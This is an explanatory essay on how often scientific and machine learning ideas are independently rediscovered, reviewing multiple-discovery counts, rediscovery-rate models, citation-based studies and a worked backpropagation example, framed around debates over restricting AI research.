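# Independent reinvention of machine learning ideas: the evidence on multiple discovery, and whether lost methods would be found again

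## What independent reinvention means and why it matters for AI

Independent reinvention happens when two or more people arrive at the same idea without knowing of each other's work. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules, has its own cases. The best known is backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks. These cases raise the question of how soon people would rediscover the key methods of modern AI if those methods vanished from memory and print but today's mathematics and computers remained.

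The answer matters to two camps in AI policy. One wants to halt or restrict the field. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would restrict research on AI algorithms as well as the use of AI chips. The other camp holds that nobody can stop AI's development. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, base this claim partly on simultaneous discovery. They argue that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, so a ban only postpones them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replied that this determinism goes too far and that people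 can still choose which technologies to develop faster.

Barnett and colleagues concede that restrictions can delay a technology, and the treaty's drafters want such a delay, potentially for decades. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the delay would last. Restricting research would achieve little if a missing method were rediscovered within three years, but it would achieve most of what the drafters want if rediscovery took thirty. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate the delay.

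### Neural networks in brief

The methods discussed here mostly concern neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple operation such as replacing a negative total with zero. The weights determine how the network responds to any input. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher and colleagues, and engineers do not set them by hand.

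Training sets the network's weights. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. In the first stage of training a language model, the loss is low when the network gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well the model compresses text. Training also needs the gradient, which lists, for each weight, which way and how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. The training program shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with a new batch, many thousands of times. (Language models then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good answers shape how they solve problems and deal with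 users.) Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, whereas nudging the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each.

Losing some methods would matter more than losing others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Backpropagation is much more fundamental. The computational psychologist Jon Cohen told MIT Technology Review that all of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is based on it.

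### Multiples, singletons, rediscovery and leakage

Much of the vocabulary comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) uses "multiples" as shorthand for discoveries that scientists make independently, at the same time or years apart. The modern process for smelting aluminium is a multiple because Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found it in 1886.

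A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team ever made. An example would be a protein structure that one laboratory works out while nobody else is trying. The qualification matters because once a finding is published, the people best able to make it independently read about it and move on to something else. Merton went further and hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and that singletons are what need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke picks out one of the more plausible arguments for this, that scientists worry so much about priority that they must expect somebody else to get there. The argument is rather weak, because this worry shows only that scientists believe they have rivals, and those rivals may still fail. The hypothesis is also very hard to test,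 since a defender can always claim that a singleton would have been a multiple if publication hadn't stopped others from pursuing it.

Rediscovery means finding something again, without access to the earlier work, after people had forgotten it, ignored it or kept it secret. For example, many discoveries by the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish remained unknown after his death, and later scientists made them again. Every rediscovery is a multiple, but some multiples, such as the aluminium process, are not rediscoveries, because neither man's result had been lost.

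The rediscovery rate is the chance that, in a given year, someone finds an idea that is not available to them. If the rate is *p* and stays constant, the chance that the idea is still missing after *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, calculates that an idea has a 54 percent chance of still being missing after twenty years if the rate is 3 percent, but only a 12 percent chance if the rate is 10 percent. A modest difference in the rate can therefore change whether a lost idea is likely to have been found again.

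The constant rate is a convenient assumption, though, and probably a poor one. Merton warned that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. The most important is the number of competent people working on the problem. Historians usually do not know how many people tried and failed, so they cannot say how many it takes to make success likely. Merton, writing about research funding, pointed out that paying for only one or two attempts could make an otherwise inevitable discovery uncertain. A ban on research would reduce the number of attempts much more than such a funding policy.

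Leakage is any route by which a supposed rediscoverer already had part of the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions another team's language model, trained on old text and meant to know nothing after 1930, that correctly named who was US president in 1936. Leakage can also be subtler. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a credible bomb from unclassified material. They had no access to the secret design, but they knew that atomic bombs work, which the first designers had to establish. A researcher who knows that a solution exists also knows that the search is worth the trouble, and often roughly where to look.

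### Deriving, recognising and making it work

To bring a lost method back into use, people have to derive it again, recognise its worth, and make it work at a useful scale. Different people may take these steps, in different decades. People who argue that reinvention is inevitable often treat the three steps as one.

Deriving an idea means working it out correctly, on paper or in a small program. For some methods this step is short. Backpropagation needs the chain rule, a standard piece of calculus, and several people derived the method long before most of the field took an interest.

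Recognition means seeing that the derived idea matters and pursuing it. Merton noted that scientists have often published a new idea only for colleagues to overlook it until someone else came upon it independently. New Things Under the Sun describes the most fragile ideas as those whose importance becomes plain only afterwards. Few people look for such ideas, so if one researcher gives up, there may be no one else to find them. This counts against the inevitability argument, because competition protects an idea when many people can already see its value, and several of the methods that now matter most in AI did not look valuable when they first appeared.

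An idea also has to work in practice. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs far larger than researchers were used to. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told Li that the project was too far ahead of the field, and other researchers doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures. Someone who had derived every relevant formula by 2007 would still have lacked the data to show what the formulas could do.

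Even complete instructions may not be enough to reproduce a result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Newer models released during the study had evidently memorised the paper, so their attempts tested whether they could carry out a known idea, not whether they could invent it. They still did not match the published result, and Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas is itself a bottleneck.

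If four people wrote down the same formula and three of them did nothing with it, the episode is good evidence that the formula is easy to derive, but it is also evidence that its value is hard to see. Anyone who cites the case as proof that the method was inevitable is ignoring how easily its value was missed.

### Forgotten methods and suppressed methods

In the opening question, AI's key methods are forgotten, meaning that nobody remembers them and no accessible record describes them. A law or treaty would instead leave them suppressed, meaning that some people still know them but a government bans them or an organisation keeps them secret.

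It is not obvious whether a suppressed method or a forgotten one would return sooner. Everyone knows that a suppressed method exists and what it achieved, which is already a lot of help to anyone trying to recreate it. The people who know the details can defect, talk or carry on in private, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of people with the skills to contribute to frontier AI research is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. But anyone who tries to recreate the method risks punishment and can't collaborate openly. Anyone can look for a forgotten method without that risk, but nobody knows there is anything to find. Because of these differences, evidence about how one kind of method returns is a poor guide to the other.

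The thought experiment tests independent reinvention only if the products disappear along with the papers. Anyone who used a working chatbot would know that machines can hold a conversation, and an engineer with access to its weights could learn much more.

A suppressed method can also become partly forgotten. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb design depends on skills that people have but that equations and diagrams don't capture. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned those skills, nuclear weapons would become, in a qualified sense, uninvented, and building them again would resemble a second invention. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the Soviet bomb as an example. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence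 a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and the project was Stalin's top priority, but they still needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing skill doesn't explain all of it.

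It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Textbook knowledge survives a halt, as MacKenzie and Spinardi accept. Software also preserves more of its makers' skill than a blueprint does, because people can rerun a working training program. But building a better program is harder than running an old one, and practical experience matters for building it.

### The kinds of evidence

All the evidence on whether lost AI methods would be found again is indirect, because nobody has removed a major method and measured how long it took to be reinvented. Each kind of evidence has its own typical weakness.

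The oldest evidence comes from lists of multiples, which are discoveries that more than one person made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled about 150 cases, and others have added many since. But compilers look for coincidences and don't count the discoveries that only one person made. As New Things Under the Sun points out, such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often it happens. Famous discoveries also tend to attract the most competitors, so a list of them will include an unusually high share of multiples. Systematic counts do better, but they still miss anyone who would have made the same discovery but stopped after reading the first discoverer's paper.

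Case histories can follow a single method through derivation, neglect and success, which a count cannot do. But they are vulnerable to hindsight, because the historian knows which formula turned out to matter and searches old papers for anything that resembles it. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, observes that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have focused on theorem proving, logic programming, expert systems and heuristic search. Many of the witnesses also have credit at stake. Merton's rule of thumb was that a scientific biography that says its subject cared little about priority will probably describe a priority dispute within a few pages. *The Missing Interdiscipline* finds that machine learning does not yet have dedicated history written to historians' standards, and calls on the field's researchers to make room for it.

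Divided and secretive research communities come closer to a natural experiment, since each side works for years without the other's results. But the separation is rarely complete, and even limited contact can be enough to pass on a small idea. During the First World War, for example, journals from enemy countries still arrived, more than a year late.

Experiments with computers allow tighter control. Some researchers set a program to search for learning algorithms built from elementary mathematical operations, while others test language models that supposedly were never trained on a result or have had it removed. In both cases, the main danger is that knowledge of the answer leaks into the experiment. The designer of an automated search already knows the answer and chooses the building blocks and the measure of success, so these choices may supply part of the discovery. With language models,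 it is hard to establish that the knowledge is really absent. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop recalling classic algorithms, then gave them problems that called for those algorithms. They acknowledge that this training is not guaranteed to remove the knowledge completely, so a success may be partly recall.

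## Counts of multiple discovery in science, patents and machine learning

Ogburn and Thomas titled their 1922 list of multiples *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, and sociologists mostly answered yes. They reasoned that because Elisha Gray applied for a patent on the telephone at nearly the same time as Alexander Graham Bell, the world would still have had telephones without Bell. With 150 such cases, the individual inventor starts to look dispensable. This theory was itself a multiple, since the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber had already argued along these lines in 1917, and Merton found the same hypothesis in Macaulay, Comte, Engels and many others.

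Merton's conditions for inevitability include accumulated knowledge, tools, and enough people working on the problem. Someone who asks whether a lost AI method would be found again is assuming that most of the knowledge and the tools are available, but not that enough people are working on the problem. Merton also thought inevitability was compatible with genius. He described a great scientist as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken a considerable number of them.

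*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) puts Merton's own collection at 264 multiples from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later reached a count of 1,434 after a decade of manual searching. Neither count gives the share of discoveries that were multiples, because nobody knows the total number of discoveries. Merton's multiples would be 26 percent of 1,000 discoveries but only about a quarter of one percent of 100,000. It isn't even clear how to count discoveries, since the telephone could be counted as one, as in a schoolbook, or as dozens, as in a patent office. It is also unclear when two discoveries are the same. Two people who both invented the light bulb may have made quite different bulbs, and a compiler who wants a match can usually describe them loosely enough to get one.

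### Estimating how many discoveries nobody made

A simple probability model seems to offer a way around the missing denominator. In this model, there is a large pool of possible discoveries. Many people could make each one, but each person has only a small chance of doing so, and nobody's success affects anyone else's. If the average number of discoverers per idea is *m*, the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The share of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is e<sup>−*m*</sup>*m*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!, so the share that nobody finds (*k* = 0) is e<sup>−*m*</sup>.

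Historians can't count the ideas that nobody found, but they have lists of doublets (discoveries with two independent discoverers) and triplets (with three). Under the model, doublets make up e<sup>−*m*</sup>*m*<sup>2</sup>/2 of the pool and triplets e<sup>−*m*</sup>*m*<sup>3</sup>/6. The ratio of triplets to doublets is therefore *m*/3, so *m* is three times that ratio and can be calculated without knowing the size of the pool.

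A hypothetical list of 300 doublets and 100 triplets has a triplet-to-doublet ratio of one third, so *m* is 1 and the share of ideas with no discoverer is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37 percent. The implied pool holds about 1,630 ideas: 600 with no discoverer, 600 with one, and about 430 with two or more. Other ratios give very different pools.

| Triplets per 100 doublets | *m* | Never made | Made once | Made more than once |
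|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 33 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 67 | 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |

The middle row describes a world with hundreds of multiples in which more than a third of the possible discoveries never happen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that multiples prove inevitability. Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, contrasts two views of discovery. The zeitgeist view is that the state of a society and its knowledge determines what people will find. The chance view is that discovery is partly an accident, as when Alexander Fleming came upon penicillin without looking for it. The Poisson model produces plenty of multiples from chance alone, although sociologists usually cite them as evidence for the zeitgeist view.

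Simonton tested the model against historical lists in 1978, as did the sociologists Brannigan and Wanner in 1983. The model makes strong assumptions. It treats the list as a fair sample, but compilers are more likely to notice a discovery with three claimants than one with two, because it is more famous. This would push the estimate of *m* up. The model also assumes that nobody gives up on hearing that someone else has succeeded, but publication stops many would-be third discoverers, which pushes the estimate down.

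A deeper problem is that the doublets and triplets contain no direct information about the ideas nobody found. If the pool included a thousand more ideas that were too hard for anyone, the list of multiples would stay the same, but the share of discoveries never made would go up. Chance models in which scientists hear of each other's successes and failures, or in which some ideas are easier than others, can predict the same mix of doublets and triplets but different numbers of missing discoveries.

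The Poisson distribution also doesn't fit well. Li and colleagues examined Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 multiples among protein structures and 624 that they extracted from citation records. All four had more discoveries with many discoverers than the Poisson formula predicts, probably because some ideas are easier to find than others. That can make the estimate of unfound ideas much too low. Suppose that half of all ideas have an average of 0.2 discoverers and the other half an average of 2. The formula applied to the resulting doublets and triplets gives an *m* of about 1.9, which implies that 15 percent of ideas remain unfound. The estimate falls well short of the true 48 percent because nearly all the multiples come from the easier ideas.

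### Measured rates

A better method is to take all the ideas of some kind and count how many were found more than once. New Things Under the Sun collects several such attempts.

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. About 63 percent said that a rival had beaten them to a result at least once, and 16 percent said that it had happened more than once. Only 1.2 percent said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If the typical respondent was halfway through, the risk over a whole project is about twice that, or roughly 2.5 percent. This fits the 63 percent figure, since a scientist who takes on forty projects at that risk has a 64 percent chance of being beaten at least once. But the survey relies on scientists' own judgement of what counts as the same result, and it misses rivals they had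 never heard of.

The economists Hill and Stein had much better data. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their finished models in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps each model confidential until publication. The deposits therefore show when two or more teams completed the same work without having seen each other's. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The database comes close to a census of the field, which no other study here has. But solving a protein structure is an unusual kind of discovery, because everyone can see which structures are missing and knows what a solution would look like. Duplicates were uncommon even so, perhaps because there were so many proteins to choose from.

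Painter and colleagues built a vocabulary of technical terms from articles on evolutionary medicine published between 1991 and 2006, then looked for new terms from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new terms that stayed in use, 197, or 5.6 percent, entered the field through more than one article in the same year. Some of those articles share an author, so New Things Under the Sun guesses that the real figure is nearer 2 or 3 percent. Most of these terms came from other fields, and two authors who borrow the same term in the same year may have read the same article, which would be leakage rather than independent discovery.

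Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for "twin" papers by looking for pairs that later authors habitually cite together inside the same brackets, and found 10,927 pairs. Many twins had similar wording and appeared back to back in one issue of a journal, which is how editors often acknowledge a tie. The pairs are a tiny fraction of PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but most papers could never have qualified, because the method needs at least five citations to each twin and at least three papers citing both whose full text is available. New Things Under the Sun argues that the rate must be well below 3 percent as long as at least one paper in a hundred could have qualified. But one paper in a hundred is 293,000 papers, and 10,927 pairs would be 3.7 percent of them, which is above 3 percent. If one in ten qualified, the rate would be about 0.4 percent. Bikard's pairs are good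 evidence that twins exist, but they are little help in estimating how common twins are.

Patents give the lowest rate of multiple discovery. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, equivalent to 0.02 percent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the relevant years. This surely understates how often people have the same idea. An interference could happen only if both inventors applied and the office noticed the overlap, and an inventor who saw a rival's product on sale might never have applied.

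Reinvention that happens years later can be measured through patent rejections. Cotropia and Schwartz checked whether examiners had used any of 1.4 million American patents, issued between 1999 and 2007, to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Over about a decade, 14 percent of the patents were used this way. Many of those rejections concern a single overly broad claim that the applicant then narrows. In another sample, examiners rejected 56 percent of applications for lack of novelty at some stage, but only 32 percent of all applications ultimately failed. Even if every failure was due to lack of novelty, at most 57 percent of the applications rejected on that ground failed. Applying that limit lowers the 14 percent to 8 percent per decade, or about 0.8 percent a year.

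The 0.8 percent figure is hard to interpret. It misses applicants who searched the records and found their idea already there, since they would have dropped it, and it includes people who knew of the earlier patent and hoped to get a close imitation past the examiner. When the patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of when it granted them, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent. The other overlaps persisted even though applicants could have read the earlier application, which suggests that ignorance explains only a minority of the overlaps.

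The rates run from 0.02 percent to about 3 percent, but the higher figures are less certain than they look. Hagstrom's 2.5 percent depends on the assumption that respondents were halfway through their projects, and the 2 to 3 percent for evolutionary medicine depends on a guess about how much to subtract from 5.6 percent. Only the protein figure comes straight from the data. None of these studies covers machine learning, and all of them count only finished work, so they leave out anyone who derived something and set it aside.

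### From a risk of losing the race to a wait for rediscovery

None of these studies measured the rediscovery rate directly. New Things Under the Sun estimates it from the risk of being scooped. Suppose a researcher faces a 2.5 percent risk of being scooped during a one-year project, then abandons the project. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2.5 percent a year, the probability that no one has published it after twenty years is 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 60 percent. The table compares this rate with the 0.8 percent from patents and a rate of 10 percent. For each rate, it shows how long it takes for an idea to have a 50 percent chance of being found.

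| Chance of discovery per year | Still missing after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Even chance of discovery by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 67% | 86 years |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 28% | 27 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 years |

Small changes to the assumptions alter these figures considerably. If the average project takes two years instead of one, the 2.5 percent risk is spread over twice the time, and the share still missing after twenty years rises from 60 to about 78 percent.

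New Things Under the Sun points out that the assumption of a constant rate could be wrong in either direction. As researchers fill in the knowledge around a missing idea, it may become easier to find, or they may move on and stop looking for it. A method that thousands of engineers needed every day would probably become easier to find, but researchers would probably stop looking for one that was useful only in an abandoned line of research.

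The rate can also jump when somebody asks the right question. Simonton describes an informal experiment by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who thought scientific discovery was mostly ordinary problem-solving. On eight occasions Simon told a good applied mathematician at lunch about data that followed an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones, and asked for a smooth function that would fit both. Five of the eight colleagues found one within minutes. It was the formula for black-body radiation that won Max Planck a Nobel Prize. Simon took this to show that Planck's reasoning was ordinary. But the colleagues had received a clean mathematical puzzle from someone who knew it had a good answer, and they may well have met Planck's formula as students. The episode is better evidence that derivation can be fast once someone has posed the problem, whereas the yearly rates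 above include the years in which nobody poses it.

Assuming that all ideas are equally easy to rediscover underestimates how many stay lost. Suppose the average rate of rediscovery is 2.5 percent a year, but half the ideas have a rate of 5 percent and nobody ever finds the other half. After twenty years, 68 percent of the ideas are still missing, compared with 60 percent if every idea had the average rate. For a given average rate, variation always increases the share still missing, because a very findable idea can only return once, while an unfindable one stays lost indefinitely. At the start, a missing idea in this example has an even chance of being one of the findable ones. If it is still missing after twenty years, that chance is down to about 26 percent, and its expected rate for the coming year has fallen from 2.5 to 1.3 percent. If a lost method failed to reappear in its first two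 decades, that would be a reason to expect a longer wait from then on than one would have expected at the start.

### Ideas that look important in advance

The average idea is a poor model for backpropagation or the transformer, because most papers and patents matter little and researchers have less reason to compete over them. Several of the same studies show that promising ideas draw more competitors.

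The best evidence again comes from proteins. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein structure would attract, using only information available before anyone started work, such as how much scientists had already written about the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins with more than one discoverer also collected more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17 for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence, since two teams arriving at once may draw attention to a result, but the predictions avoid that problem because they use only earlier data.

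Hagstrom's survey supports the same conclusion, because highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race even after adjusting for how many papers they had written. Patent records also support it. Examiners were more likely to use a patent against later applications if other inventors cited it often, if its owner was likely to keep paying the renewal fees, or if it was likely to end up in court. But valuable patents may also attract more imitators, so the patent evidence is weak.

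This makes a rate above 2.5 percent plausible for an important idea, but it does not establish a rate of 10 percent. New Things Under the Sun supposes a rate of 10 percent to see what would follow if important papers had much more competition than ordinary ones, and no study in the review measured it. Having 50 times as many submissions also does not multiply the annual chance of rediscovery by 50, because much of that work probably went into variants and follow-ups to a structure that somebody had already published.

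The protein evidence also concerns ideas whose value people could judge beforehand. A biologist choosing a protein has a decent sense of how much the field will care about it, but a researcher in 1970 wondering how to adjust the weights of a multilayer network had no such guide. The protein figures are therefore little help in estimating how many people would look for such a method.

### Searching citations for breakthroughs that came twice

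Recent studies have tried to replace hand-made lists with software that searches tens of millions of papers. The most ambitious claim comes from Li and colleagues, who conclude that breakthroughs are multiple and that Merton was right about their inevitability. Their method rests on a measure called the disruption index. For any paper, count the later papers that cite it but ignore its references (*N*<sub>i</sub>), those that cite both it and its references (*N*<sub>j</sub>), and those that cite only the references (*N*<sub>k</sub>). The index is

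*D* = (*N*<sub>i</sub> − *N*<sub>j</sub>) / (*N*<sub>i</sub> + *N*<sub>j</sub> + *N*<sub>k</sub>).

The index is 1 if later papers cite the new paper but none of its references, and −1 if every later paper that cites the new paper also cites its references and none cites the references alone. Li and colleagues argue that a high score means a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference. If two papers displace the same reference, they count as a multiple. Li and colleagues applied this test to 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper, by different routes, in 1936 and 1937.

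Church and Turing are a good case, but the method as a whole is much looser. As evidence that a displacing paper addresses the same problem as the paper it displaces, Li and colleagues report that the two belong to the same field 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for random pairs. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, which includes a great many different discoveries. Their other main example is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed in 1953, the year James Watson and Francis Crick published it. The two groups' work was not fully independent, because Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's group before he and Crick built their model.

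The title also claims more than the result supports. Li and colleagues found that the number of discoverers per multiple discovery has a long tail. Merton and Simonton collected only multiple discoveries, so the distribution in their lists can't show how many other breakthroughs had a single discoverer. A long tail is also compatible with there being many ideas that nobody finds, as the example with two kinds of idea showed.

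Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a more specific fault in the disruption index: it can give a simultaneous discovery a low score when one paper cites the other. In November 1974 two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle and cited each other's papers. Anyone who later cited both papers was therefore citing each one together with one of its references, which lowers that paper's score. Without the mutual citations the two papers would have scored 0.085 and 0.80. With them, they scored −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cited the rival paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, which scored 0.15. All four papers are below the cut-off of 0.2 that Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues' method will therefore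 tend to discard the best-documented kind of simultaneous discovery, in which the discoverers knew about each other by the time they published.

Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on a citation network to give each paper two vectors, or lists of numbers. One vector summarises the earlier work the paper drew on, and the other, its "future" vector, summarises the later work that drew on it. If two papers have nearly the same future vector, later scientists have used them in much the same way, as one would expect if they contain the same discovery. Among 332,518 physics papers, they picked out the 18,417 pairs from the same year whose future vectors were closest. They then checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations.

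Sixty-four of the 80 passed, but only 34 of those were independent discoveries, with authors who explicitly acknowledged a rival's work. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. For counting multiples, then, the success rate is 34 out of 80, or a little over 40 percent, and it applies only to very highly cited papers. It measures how often the method is right when it flags a pair. It doesn't measure how many simultaneous discoveries the method missed, or what share of physics papers had a twin.

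### The conference study of machine learning

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) applied the same approach to machine learning, using 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. It concluded that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics, but its data don't support this. If the conclusion were right, it would be a reason to doubt that lost AI methods would return quickly.

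Huang could calculate future vectors for 22,302 of the papers and looked for pairs from the same year with similar vectors. This produced 483,809 candidates, many of them spurious. Even the two most similar pairs matched papers on unrelated topics, because the model has very little data on a paper with hardly any citations. Huang then removed pairs with a shared author, which left 482,850, and pairs in which either paper had fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers, which left 334. Dropping papers that the software couldn't assign to a topic left 162 pairs. Both papers had the same topic in only four of these.

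The citation filter caused almost the entire fall, from 482,850 to 334. Huang's network includes only citations between ICLR papers, and most ICLR papers have few such citations. The filter was a sensible way to remove noise, but it also removed any real multiples among less-cited papers.

The headline figure of 0.20 percent comes from a separate check, which a pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cited the more-cited one. In the original pool of 483,809 candidate pairs, 975 passed. The figure is a share of candidate pairs, most of which were artefacts, not of papers. The 975 pairs could involve up to 1,950 of the 22,302 papers, or almost 9 percent, which is about three times the rate for proteins. The four pairs with a shared topic involve at most eight papers, or 0.04 percent. The study is compatible with AI having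 far more simultaneous discovery than structural biology or far less, depending on which pairs one accepts as genuine.

There is no comparable figure for physics, either. Kim and colleagues reported how many of their 80 highly cited papers passed a manual check, not what share of their candidates were real. The nearest equivalent in Huang's study is the 80 most similar pairs that survived the filters, of which 76 percent passed the automatic check. That is close to the 80 percent in physics, but the two checks are so different that the similarity means little.

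They differ most on mutual citation. Kim and colleagues accepted a physics paper as an independent discovery when its authors acknowledged their rivals, often in a late note saying that they had just learned of similar work. Huang rejected any pair in which one paper cited the other. Machine learning researchers write such notes too, so Huang's rule excludes some of the clearest cases in the field. It also lets in some very unclear ones. Only one pair among the top 80 shared a topic, and Huang presents it as the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR. Both papers are about robots that handle objects. To judge by the titles, *Toward Learning Geometric Eigen-Lengths Crucial for Robotic Fitting Tasks* proposes a way to learn useful measurements, while *A Massively Parallel Benchmark for Safe Dexterous Manipulation* provides a test suite, so it's hard to see what discovery they share.

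A search confined to one conference misses a good deal more. It misses a pair if one team submits to ICLR and the other to a rival conference, or if the second team sees the first team's paper and abandons its own. Huang found that 71 percent of rejected submissions never reappeared on preprint servers or in other indexed venues, so some twins may have disappeared that way. And because both papers must come from the same year, the study can't detect an idea published in 2017 and found again by someone else in 2023, which is much closer to how a lost method would return.

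Huang's explanation for the low count is probably at least partly right. Machine learning researchers post their papers online long before a conference meets, so a team that might have made the same discovery reads the first paper and builds on it instead. In a field that relied on slow journals, the two teams would have finished separately and been counted as a multiple discovery. If so, the low count reflects how fast news travels, and it would be just as low whether ten other teams were a month from the same result or nobody else was looking.

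## How backpropagation works and who derived it

Between about 1960 and 1987, when news travelled slowly between fields, aerospace engineers, chemical engineers, numerical analysts and psychologists derived versions of backpropagation, often without having heard of one another. Several of them later explained how they derived it, so historians can check whether they found the same thing and whether they found it independently. People who compile lists of multiple discoveries mostly assume both. The answers depend on what exactly the algorithm does.

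### A network with one hidden unit

The smallest useful example has one input, one output and one hidden unit between them. The weight *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 connects the input to the hidden unit, and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 2 connects the hidden unit to the output. The hidden unit applies the sigmoid function, σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>), to its weighted input. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The output unit passes on its weighted input unchanged. In the training example, an input of 2 should produce an output of 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the actual output and 1.

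| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total into the hidden unit, *a* | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| Output of the hidden unit, *h* | σ(1) | 0.731 |
| Output of the network, *y* | 2 × 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Loss | ½ × (1.462 − 1)² | 0.107 |
| Slope of the loss with respect to *y* | 1.462 − 1 | 0.462 |
| Slope with respect to *w*<sub>2</sub> | 0.462 × *h* | 0.338 |
| Slope with respect to *h* | 0.462 × *w*<sub>2</sub> | 0.924 |
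| Slope with respect to *a* | 0.924 × *h*(1 − *h*) | 0.182 |
| Slope with respect to *w*<sub>1</sub> | 0.182 × 2 | 0.363 |

The first four rows are the forward pass, which runs the network and measures its error. The other five are the backward pass. Each slope in it is the rate at which the loss would rise if that quantity rose slightly. The calculation starts at the output, where the slope is just the error, and applies the chain rule one link at a time. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) is the steepness of the sigmoid at the hidden unit's current value. (The last row is 0.363 and not 0.364 because the table rounds each result separately.)

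With a step size of 0.1, the training program lowers *w*<sub>1</sub> to 0.464 and *w*<sub>2</sub> to 1.966. With these new weights, the network outputs 1.409 and the loss falls from 0.107 to 0.084. We can check a slope by changing one weight by hand. Raising *w*<sub>1</sub> alone from 0.5 to 0.51 increases the loss by 0.00365, or 0.365 per unit, which is very close to the slope of 0.363 from backpropagation.

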